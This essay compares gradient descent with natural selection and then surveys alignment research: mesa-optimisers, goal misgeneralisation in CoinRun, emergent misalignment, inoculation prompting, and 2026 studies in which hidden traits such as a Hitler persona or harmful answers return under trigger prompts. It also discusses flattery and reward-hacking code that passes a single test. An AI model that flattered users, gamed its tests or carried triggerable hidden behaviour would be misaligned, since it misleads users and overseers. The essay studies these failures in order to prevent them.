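The strict rule in the table, which never keeps a rise in the loss, gives a slightly different result. About half of all small changes to x go downhill, by 0.8σ on average, so x moves downhill by about 0.4σ per proposal. This distance doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes bigger steps on steeper slopes. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the strict search corresponds to clipped gradient descent, a variant that limits the size of the steps.

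Averaging also hides how wasteful the search is in a large network. In a network with a million parameters, a random change to all of them covers a distance of about 1,000σ, but a change that the strict search keeps moves the network only about 0.8σ downhill on average. Nearly all of the movement is sideways, in directions that make little difference to the loss. Over many runs the sideways movements cancel out, so the average looks like a calculated step.

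So the result shows that trial and error can do what gradient descent does, but it doesn't follow that gradient descent works by trial and error. The search depends on the candidates it rejects, and they don't appear in its average path.

Nor does the result apply directly to organisms. Whitelam and colleagues stress that their search needs only one copy of the network and no population, and they exclude more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those in which several networks exchange information. To treat natural selection as a search of this kind, we would have to assume at least that

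- a genome is a fixed list of numbers that can vary continuously
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction
- each mutation spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears
- organisms do not mix their genes through sex
- the fitness of a genome never changes, whatever the rest of the population is like.

The last assumption rules out the game in which defectors took over from cooperators and average success fell in every generation. Gradient descent can't similarly increase its own loss if the learning rate is small enough and the loss function stays the same.

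The noise in gradient descent also differs from random mutation. Suppose two parameters of a network both respond to the brightness of a photograph. A batch of unusually bright pictures may push both up, and a dark batch may push both down, so they tend to change together, whereas random mutations would move them independently. This difference matters for predicting where a particular training run will end up, since that depends on the noise as well as the average update.

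### One law for moths and networks

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects the two processes in another way. He starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into parts, and rearranges it into

change in parameters = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is the "force", usually the slope of performance, and M is the "metric", which sets how far a given force moves the parameters. The "bias" b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum, in which each step partly continues the previous ones. The last term, ξ, is noise.

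Both of our examples fit. In the first step of gradient descent on x², the slope of performance, f, is −2, the negative of the slope of the loss. M is the learning rate, 0.1, and the change is −0.2. For the four moths with dark or pale wings, each extra millimetre of antenna went with 0.5 more relative success, so f is 0.5. M is the variance in antenna length, 1, and the average rose by 0.5 mm.

But M and f stand for different things in the two cases. For the moths, M is the variance, or how much they differed from one another. If they had all been alike, it would have been zero and nothing would have changed. A single network has no variance, so M is instead a learning rate that somebody picked. The force, f, is a slope in both cases, but the slope for antennae is a correlation, which would be 0.5 even if birds had responded only to wing colour. The slope of the loss is the effect of altering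 one parameter while leaving the others alone, which is the kind of information biologists need an intervention to get.

Frank argues that M, f, b and ξ are enough to describe the change whether or not they come from a population, and he calls his law, as first derived, "simply a notational partition of change". If he is right, we can write natural selection and gradient descent in the same form. But we could do that for almost any process that improves something, so the shared form doesn't show whether variants competed.

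### A population that nobody has built

In *Direct From Darwin* (May 2026), Grimmer complains that Frank's law sorts the parts of an optimiser (a method for lowering a loss) under evolutionary headings without showing which evolutionary process could produce it. He also thinks Whitelam and colleagues' result is of no use to biologists, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics, not population genetics.

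His own derivation begins with a population of asexual organisms whose genes are continuous numbers. Mutation is blind, meaning it is equally likely in every direction regardless of which would help, and an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. He works out from these assumptions how the population's average moves.

We can try this on x². Suppose an organism with gene value x has a fitness of e<sup>−x²</sup>, which is highest at x = 0, and the population starts as a bell curve around x = 1 with a variance of 0.1. Organisms at 0.8 then leave more than twice as many offspring as organisms at 1.2. After one generation the average is 0.833, close to the 0.8 that gradient descent gives with a learning rate of 0.1. With a variance and learning rate of 0.01, selection gives 0.9804 and gradient descent gives 0.98. Mutation widens the spread but doesn't shift the average.

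Organisms on one side of this population's average leave more offspring than organisms on the other, so the average moves without anyone calculating a slope. This is selection in the ordinary sense. Gradient descent calculates the slope and takes nearly the same step with a single number, without any offspring.

Simulating a whole population takes a lot of computation, so Grimmer divides it into small groups and follows one of them. The groups never interbreed, so the division doesn't change how the population evolves. But following a random part of the population adds noise, which he identifies with drift, and he derives how much noise there has to be. With that noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods faithfully simulate evolution under his assumptions. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also needs a change to its momentum term.

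The added noise can affect the outcome. Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere along the corridors, drops to zero at the walls, and is higher outside the single exit. The slope in a corridor is zero, so gradient descent without noise would stay where it started. A small population that drifts will eventually get out. So will a large population without drift, because mutation spreads its members along the corridors and those that hit the walls die.

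Grimmer's result applies to ordinary training only conditionally, because engineers don't normally add the noise it requires. Even if they did, the network's parameters would represent the average of an imaginary population, and the computer wouldn't carry out most of the births and deaths that make up selection. The training could therefore get that average right without being selection. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic) establishes another equivalence, between stochastic gradient descent and an evolutionary algorithm based on a model from population genetics, but it also holds only in a limit.

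### Arthur's classification

Arthur goes further than these results and claims that gradient descent is itself selection. He classes it as cumulative selection, which in his scheme needs variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and some memory of earlier states. The system is the network, and its state is the current set of parameters. The updates supply the variation. The parameters change quickly far from their best values, where the slope is steep, and hardly change near them, so good states last longer. A small learning rate supplies the memory by keeping each state similar to the one before.

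Arthur concedes that the variation is "biased by the gradient" rather than fully random. He thinks allowing for this does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding. He also says he included the case "mostly to stimulate ideas".

The concession is more damaging than he suggests. In our example x went from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 with no randomness, and it would do so every time. Arthur's first condition fails, yet the loss still falls, so gradient descent can't work by retaining lucky accidents. The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from using batches of examples, and builders accept it largely because a batch takes less compute than the full data.

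Gradient descent is closer to Asa Gray's view of evolution than to breeding. Gray thought God guided the supply of variations, which left a smaller role for selection. In gradient descent, an ordinary calculation guides the supply, which leaves no role for selection. A breeder doesn't steer mutations. She waits for pigeons with odd tails to hatch and then decides which to keep, and Darwin denied that the variations in pigeons were guided.

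A separate problem is that Arthur's measure of persistence depends on how steep the loss is, not how high. For example, the loss x²/(1 + x²) is high but nearly flat far from its minimum at x = 0.

| x | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.196 |

The state at x = 10 has a hundred times the loss of the state at x = 0.1, but it changes a hundred times more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, x takes about 13,000 steps to get from 10 to 1 and then about 18 more to reach 0.1. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature that makes a state last longer, so by his definition 10 is a better adaptation than 0.1. His account works for x², which is steeper where the loss is higher, but a real network's loss can be flat in places where the network performs badly.

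Flatness sometimes matters in evolution. Grimmer cites experiments with digital organisms in which, at high mutation rates, types that mutations harmed less outcompeted the types with the highest fitness. This effect is called "survival of the flattest". But the less easily harmed types spread because their offspring did well despite mutations, and a type that did badly with or without mutations would have lost.

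### Selection, control and prediction

Some writers on AI use "selection" more broadly, to mean one of two ways of hitting a target. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) gives a search program as an example of selection. The program can try any option, find out how good it is and go on to another, and only its final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has a single flight and must correct its course using what its sensors detect. A bad turn early on may put the target out of reach.

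Demski puts stochastic gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side. His comparison of work done in advance with work done live best shows why. He says nobody minds if a network performs terribly for the first million steps of training, as long as the last version is good. He adds that nobody would want to run the same training on a live website, because performance can get much worse for a while before it improves.

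But a single update looks more like control. There is one set of parameters, the gradient acts as a sensor reading, and each step begins where the last one ended. Demski describes a search that considers only small changes to its latest option as containing a controller that helps it search efficiently. By his standard, a training run would then be selection, because people discard every version but the last, while the individual steps would be control. He ends unsure whether his distinction between selection and control classifies processes or only ways of analysing them.

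A reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, compares gradient descent to the way the bacterium *E. coli* swims. This comparison fits the individual steps of gradient descent better than natural selection does. *E. coli* swims fairly straight when its flagella turn one way and tumbles at random when they turn the other way. It swims straight for longer when food is getting more plentiful, so it ends up near the food without any other bacterium having to starve.

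Raymond Douglas, in *Optimisation*, makes a different distinction, between prediction and selection. He writes that when something is very good at producing an outcome, either it acts on predictions about how to produce that outcome, or a process has selected its behaviour for producing it. A hacker who finds a way into a secure system relies on prediction, while bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection. He lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, and a program that searches ahead through Connect Four moves as predictive. He presents the division as a matter of degree, and wants readers to stop assuming that whatever reliably reaches an outcome must have intended it.

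One commenter on the post objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that "with a squint" it is the same as natural selection, since we can think of all the possible small steps as competing on how far each would lower the loss. Gradient descent does go in the steepest direction, but that doesn't require comparing the possible steps, just as a marble starts rolling down the steepest slope without any comparison of slopes.

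The slope is a sort of forecast. At x = 1 it implies that lowering x by 0.2 will cut the loss by about 0.4, and the actual cut is 0.36. So the update rule relies on prediction, if only a fraction of a step ahead. Douglas can accept this, because he is classifying the behaviour of the trained network. A network may play an Atari game well without predicting anything, because earlier updates made high-scoring moves more likely. His "selective" then means roughly "shaped by past results", a useful category that includes much besides selection among variants.

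The choice of method may also affect the result. The first commenter cites research in which evolution strategies, methods that do try out many variants of a network, produced different behaviour in a language model than gradient descent did. If the finding holds up, it is a practical reason not to treat the two as the same process.

### Where people do the choosing

CuriousApe11 points out that people choose a network's architecture (how its parts connect), the method for setting its starting parameters, and gradient descent itself. In animals, natural selection produced the counterparts of all three, including the rules by which connections in the brain change with experience. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within one brain, and the engineers' work to evolution. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes broadly agreed in his answer, but noted that others, such as the psychologist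 Steven Pinker, think learning within a lifetime matters less.

People also set the loss and the data, which determine which direction is downhill. These choices act as selecting conditions, as soot and birds do for peppered moths, even though no variants compete during the updates.

At other stages there are several candidates, because builders often don't know which settings will work and so try a few. Suppose a team trains our one-parameter network for 20 steps with each of three learning rates. With 0.01 the final loss is 0.45, with 0.1 it is 0.0001, and with 1.1 it is about 1,470. The team keeps the second network and deletes the others. So far it has used a sieve on a fixed list of three. The process becomes cumulative selection on settings if the team goes on to try new learning rates close to 0.1, and then others close to the best of those.

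A team can also choose among copies of the network saved during a single run, perhaps every thousand steps, by testing each on examples left out of training. The last copy usually has a low loss on the training examples, but an earlier one may do better on the held-out examples because the later updates fitted quirks of the training data. If the team releases the earlier copy, it has chosen by performance on the held-out examples, whereas the updates were computed to reduce loss on the training examples.

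A team can also choose among a model's outputs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give several answers to one question, and a person or a scoring program can keep the best. Some kinds of training also use the scores to update the network. Suppose a model gives four answers to a sum and a program marks two right. The next update makes answers like those two more likely and answers like the other two less likely, and the updated network produces the later answers. This process has variation, unequal success and retention over many rounds, so we can say almost literally that training selected for answers that the program marks right. But the variants are answers, and gradient descent still changes a single network.

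Only some of this selection involves a chooser, such as a person who reads two answers and prefers the clearer one. A script that deletes every saved copy of a model except the one with the lowest loss isn't a chooser, because it doesn't do anything for a reason. It is a selecting condition that somebody arranged, like the cage in which a breeder keeps moths.

People's intentions affect training only through what they set up. Suppose an engineer wants x to be 0 but mistypes the loss as (x − 3)². Every update will move x towards 3, and her intention will make no difference until she corrects the formula. The breeder who wanted long antennae but mated his dark moths was in the same position. Real cases are less obvious. If the people who label photographs call one wolf in twenty a dog, the updates will lower the loss partly by fitting those mistakes, although nobody wanted that.

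## 2019 to 2026: what "training selected for it" shows about an AI system

A network that fits mislabelled wolves gives the outputs that lowered its loss, whatever its builders wanted. It is harder to work out how a trained system will behave in situations that training never covered. Suppose users rate a language model's answers and tend to prefer flattering ones, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. People who say that training selected for flattery sometimes go on to draw a much stronger conclusion:

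1. Training rewarded flattering answers.
2. So the model came to flatter the users who rated it.
3. So the model has the goal of winning approval.
4. So in new situations it will look for ways to win approval, including ways it never used in training.

Step 2 is reasonable if the training worked. Step 3 adds a claim about what goes on inside the model, and step 4 is a prediction that depends on that claim. A company that rewards honest answers and concludes that its model values honesty is making the same kind of inference, so any doubt about the flattery inference applies to this one too.

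### A purpose and a goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what somebody optimised it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but isn't trying to. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A program that plans routes does this, but networks that classify images generally don't, however accurate training has made them.

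If a trained network did plan, we would need to distinguish two objectives. The base objective is the measure that training improves, such as reward, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to compare its own plans. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happens to produce. After training ends, the base objective has no further effect on the network's actions, which depend on its parameters and inputs.

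In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system learns to find its way to the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the system might go to the door, or it might go just as skilfully to a red object. They describe training as selecting between possible systems, which gradient descent doesn't literally do. Their argument doesn't depend on this, because it requires only that the two objectives agree throughout training.

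The argument shows that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A model that flatters might have the goal of winning approval, a different goal that flattery served, or no goal at all. The argument doesn't show how likely each of these is, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had a very poor understanding of when training produces optimisers.

### The argument from contraception

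In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give a superhuman AI the wrong goals. They rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Similarly, they argue, training a system for some result may produce a system that pursues other things, which accompanied the result in training but later occur without it.

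Hubinger and colleagues had already made the same comparison, but called it only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It does seem to show that a process can favour whatever leads to some result for a very long time and still produce creatures that don't aim at that result. But we can't learn from a single case how often this happens, or whether it happens in gradient descent.

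The case is also less clear than it looks. "Selection favoured reproduction" is a loose way of saying that various traits spread because they helped their bearers reproduce. Raising fitness was not a further trait, any more than it was in the case of the polar bear's coat. In people, there was presumably selection for wanting sex, wanting children and looking after them, and most people still do these things. Some critics add that people limited family size long before modern contraception, in foraging societies partly by infanticide and neglect. They conclude that people still pursue much of what there was selection for, which would be mildly encouraging for anyone training an AI system.

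Defenders of the argument can reply that this concedes what they need. If people have desires that merely tended to lead to descendants, a trained system could have goals that merely tended to lead to high scores. If men aimed to have as many descendants as possible, they would pay large sums to donate sperm. And someone who wanted the human population to grow wouldn't be comforted to learn that people had kept exactly the desires their ancestors had, if those desires now led to fewer children.

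### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner and Sam Ringer, writing separately in 2022, objected that reward changes a model and need not be something the model seeks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the reward is a score that a program converts into a change in the model's parameters. The model need not receive the score as an input, whereas a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting tastes the biscuit and may sit next time to get another. A model may flatter people after training simply because training has made flattering sentences more probable.

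This is a good objection to the claim that a model must want whatever its trainers rewarded, or must want reward itself, but it doesn't show that no model will. Language models have processed a lot of text about ratings and the people who give them. If a model worked out what a rater would like before it answered, and these answers scored well, the updates would make it more likely to answer in this way. The resulting behavior might deserve to be called approval-seeking.

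Whether training leads to such a model depends partly on the model it starts from. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it doesn't jump to a very different model just because that model would score better. A breeder is similarly limited by the animals she has. It is therefore weak evidence that training will produce a certain kind of model if that kind would get the highest score.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

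Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people who compare evolution with AI training misdescribe evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI capabilities that some researchers fear.) Like CuriousApe11, he separates natural selection from what each brain learns within a lifetime. Even if a brain makes only two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. When the person dies, nearly all of that learning is lost except what culture passes on, and selection changes the population's genes slightly. Nobody trains AI systems by letting each one learn from scratch for a billion steps, deleting it, and slightly changing the design of the next.

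Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system behaving differently in a new environment. He describes past and present people as different "training runs", because brains in cities learned there rather than among foragers. It isn't surprising that two fresh copies of a network behave differently after learning from different data.

Defenders of the comparison can accept that evolution is a strange learning process. They reply that a claim about every learning process, such as "what you reward is what the learner will want", must still hold for evolution. That seems right, but it only helps against claims about every learning process. Someone who claims only that gradient descent usually gives a network the goals its builders reward can agree with Pope that human evolution is poor evidence either way.

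Pope expects that training a model to do X in circumstance Y mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. This is plausible, but it leaves open which circumstances count as similar. If the training mazes had red doors, a new maze could resemble them by having a blue door or a red vase.

Another proposal is to compare training with selective breeding. Like breeders, AI developers choose which traits to favour and in what environment. Breeding has often gone well. Dogs, for example, have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Unlike breeders, developers also don't have to wait for useful variations to appear.

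This comparison captures how much the developer controls, but someone can control what a process favours without controlling what it produces. The breeder who wanted long antennae arranged every mating, and there was still selection for dark wings in his cage. We also know dogs mainly from homes and farms, which are much like the places where people bred them. People who favour the comparison admit that an extremely intelligent dog might not want what we want, since it might prefer a more devoted owner to any human. They also accept that no comparison can replace studying gradient descent itself.

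### Two traits of one system, and two systems with one record

There are two reasons why it can be unclear what training selected for. The first is that traits can occur together. Suppose a model solves sums, and all its correct answers are also polite. A scoring program checks only the final number, but the updates make the model both more accurate and more polite. This is the same problem as the heart that pumps and thumps, and we can settle it the same way, by changing one trait at a time and running the scoring program again.

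In the mazes with red doors, we can know everything about the reward and still not know what we have trained. A network that goes to doors and a network that goes to red things would do exactly the same in every training maze, so they would have the same loss. The loss therefore can't determine which one we get. That depends on where training starts and how the learning method changes the parameters.

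A very small network can illustrate this. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if a coin is in view, and the second is 3 if a wall is in view, because the wall fills more of the picture. With parameters a and b, the output is a times the first input plus b times the second. During training, the coin is always beside the wall and the output should be 1, so the loss is (a + 3b − 1)². The loss is zero for any values of a and b that satisfy a + 3b = 1.

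| Learning method | Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Output for coin and wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient descent | (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.15) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Equal small steps for a and b | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

All three networks perform perfectly in training. Starting from zero, gradient descent produces a network that responds mostly to the wall, because changing b affects the output three times as much as changing a. A network that already responded to coins ends up responding more to them than to the wall. If we saw only the training data and the final loss, we couldn't tell which of these networks we had.

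### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simple video game called CoinRun. The AI agent playing the game starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

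The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers had written the reward rule themselves, so there was no doubt about what training had rewarded, yet the prediction "it was rewarded for getting coins, so it will go for coins" was false. Moving right didn't merely accompany the rewarded behavior, as politeness did in the sums, because it was how the agents reached the coin. We could say that training selected for both moving right and reaching the coin, but we couldn't have predicted from that which of them the agents would do once moving right no longer guaranteed reaching the coin.

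Two later replications found the same behaviour. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent can run into the coin on its way to the end without seeking it. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers put the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it and ran on to the end.

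An agent that runs to the right might be aiming for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and passed through every time. But the training method also produces a "critic", a part of the system that estimates how much reward is coming, and its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The coin, the wall and moving right had always gone together in training, and the two parts of the system had learned to respond to different ones.

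In another of their experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so they could not rely on its position. They then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the learning method or how the objects looked on the screen.

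When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. In the *Goal Misgeneralization* replication, placing it anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in a level. Changing the training examples also works for the small network, but slowly. Suppose one training example in a hundred shows a coin alone, for which the output should be 1, and another shows a wall alone, for which it should be 0. Then only a = 1 and b = 0 bring the loss to zero. Starting from the first network in the table, with a learning rate of 0.05, training takes about 1,300 steps to reduce the output for a wall alone from 0.9 to 0.09.

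Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing some reward or if it was following an arbitrary rule. In a grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing something when it walked steadily to where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 when it got stuck after its starting point moved. Something that pursues a goal by this test is what this reference calls an as-if agent. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't shown that their agents search through plans, as Hubinger's optimisers do. We can therefore predict that an agent will move to the right without settling whether it represents anything as a goal.

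### The same answers under different instructions

The CoinRun researchers changed the situations in which agents earned reward. In October 2025, two groups studying language models changed only the instructions that came before the answers the models were trained on, a technique called inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers, training it further to make them more probable. The model learned to answer other kinds of question in capitalised Spanish too. In a second version, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but often still used capitals. When the added instruction was to capitalise,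 the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

Every training answer had both traits, so the answers alone couldn't determine which one would carry over. The researchers suggest that the instruction made one trait more likely in the model's answers. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so raising it further lowers the loss very little. The updates are then less likely to make the model speak Spanish in general.

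To test this, they first taught another model, Qwen2.5, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked much less well than an instruction to use capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The technique matters more when the unwanted trait is dangerous. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code that users hadn't requested also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, though the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code did not reduce the misalignment.

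Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated. Each program passed the one test shown in the question by giving a fixed answer, and failed on other inputs. When they added an instruction during training to write code that would pass only that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer cheating ones. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model was better at writing correct programs than it had been before training.

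They also found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually prevented it better afterwards. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour beforehand, so the rule couldn't be used to choose between them. Small changes in wording also mattered. In an experiment about agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

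The trained behaviour wasn't really the same in these experiments, because speaking Spanish when told to is different from speaking it unprompted. A description of what training selected for therefore has to include the circumstances. "Training selected for Spanish" fits both versions of the first experiment, although the model went on speaking Spanish by default in only one of them.

### What came back in 2026

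Tan and colleagues had noticed that some instructions could still bring the unwanted traits back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in detail in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. When they asked the resulting models their name, in the format the 90 answers had used, 31% of the replies were "Hitler". They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when they gave the model no instruction. When they gave it the same instruction as in training, nearly 100% of the replies were "Hitler".

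Other instructions could have a similar effect, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Some models trained with "When roleplaying, be funny!" never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies, although they had all learned from the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. This is close to the problem of the red doors, except that the researchers could see how much the trained models varied.

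The researchers found the same kind of effect without inoculation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. Pope's expectation that models do similar things in similar circumstances holds here, but a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was safe.

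These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model usually learns from its own answers. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong trivia answers and then trained it on them. With the training instruction in place, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. This is evidence that inoculation is useful in practice, but the GPT-4.1 result suggests that training a model on its own answers may not remove the hidden trait.

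Two other papers from 2026 report similar problems. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, researchers taught models a made-up word for a special setting and used it in the training instructions. Afterwards the models scored 0.21 for misalignment on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. Mentioning a quarantine raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that instructions meant to bring out misalignment before training often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. These failures make it harder to choose an instruction by the rule Wichers and colleagues proposed.

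*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the instructions that most strongly revive a trait put the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. It finds that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning does. The evidence is a correlation, from two behaviours in one family of models, so it doesn't show that the internal state causes the trait to return. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to train on good answers under neutral, unrelated and contradictory instructions as well. Like moving the coin in a few levels, this breaks the link between the trait and things that happened to accompany it.

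### From a training record to a prediction

Suppose a company rewards a coding assistant for admitting when a program it wrote fails a test, and says that training selected for honesty about failures. The company wants to know whether the assistant will admit failures that its users cannot notice. It should first check that the reward depended on admitting failures. If the scoring program only looked for the word "failed", the assistant could have scored just as well by using the word when nothing had gone wrong.

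If the scoring program had checked the admissions properly, against a log of the test results, the rules "admit every failure" and "admit every failure that appears in the log" would have produced the same answers throughout training. The company can't tell from the reward or a low loss which rule the assistant learned. It has to test the assistant where the rules give different answers, for example by planting faults that its engineers know about but the log leaves out. If the assistant admits those faults too, it probably isn't following the rule about the log.

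Other rules may still fit the results, such as admitting only faults that look planted, so the company should vary how it hides the faults. It should include prompts that resemble the training instructions, because the unwanted traits in Dubiński's models came back under such prompts after ordinary questions had revealed none. It should also repeat the training with different random choices. If only some of the resulting models admit hidden faults, the reward and the data don't by themselves determine whether a model will do so, and the company can rely only on what it has found about the model it plans to release.

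The company would need more than a record of admissions to claim that the assistant has honesty as a goal. It could block the usual way of reporting a fault and see whether the assistant finds another, much as Langosco and colleagues opened the wall to see where their agents would go. If it finds one, that supports treating it as an as-if agent that aims to inform its users, and predicting that it will do so by means it never used in training. For situations that nobody can test in advance, the company would need to know which of the remaining rules its learning method tends to produce. Results such as the preference for yellow gems over red lines show that learning methods have such tendencies, but results about coloured shapes in a maze are little help in predicting what a coding assistant will admit.
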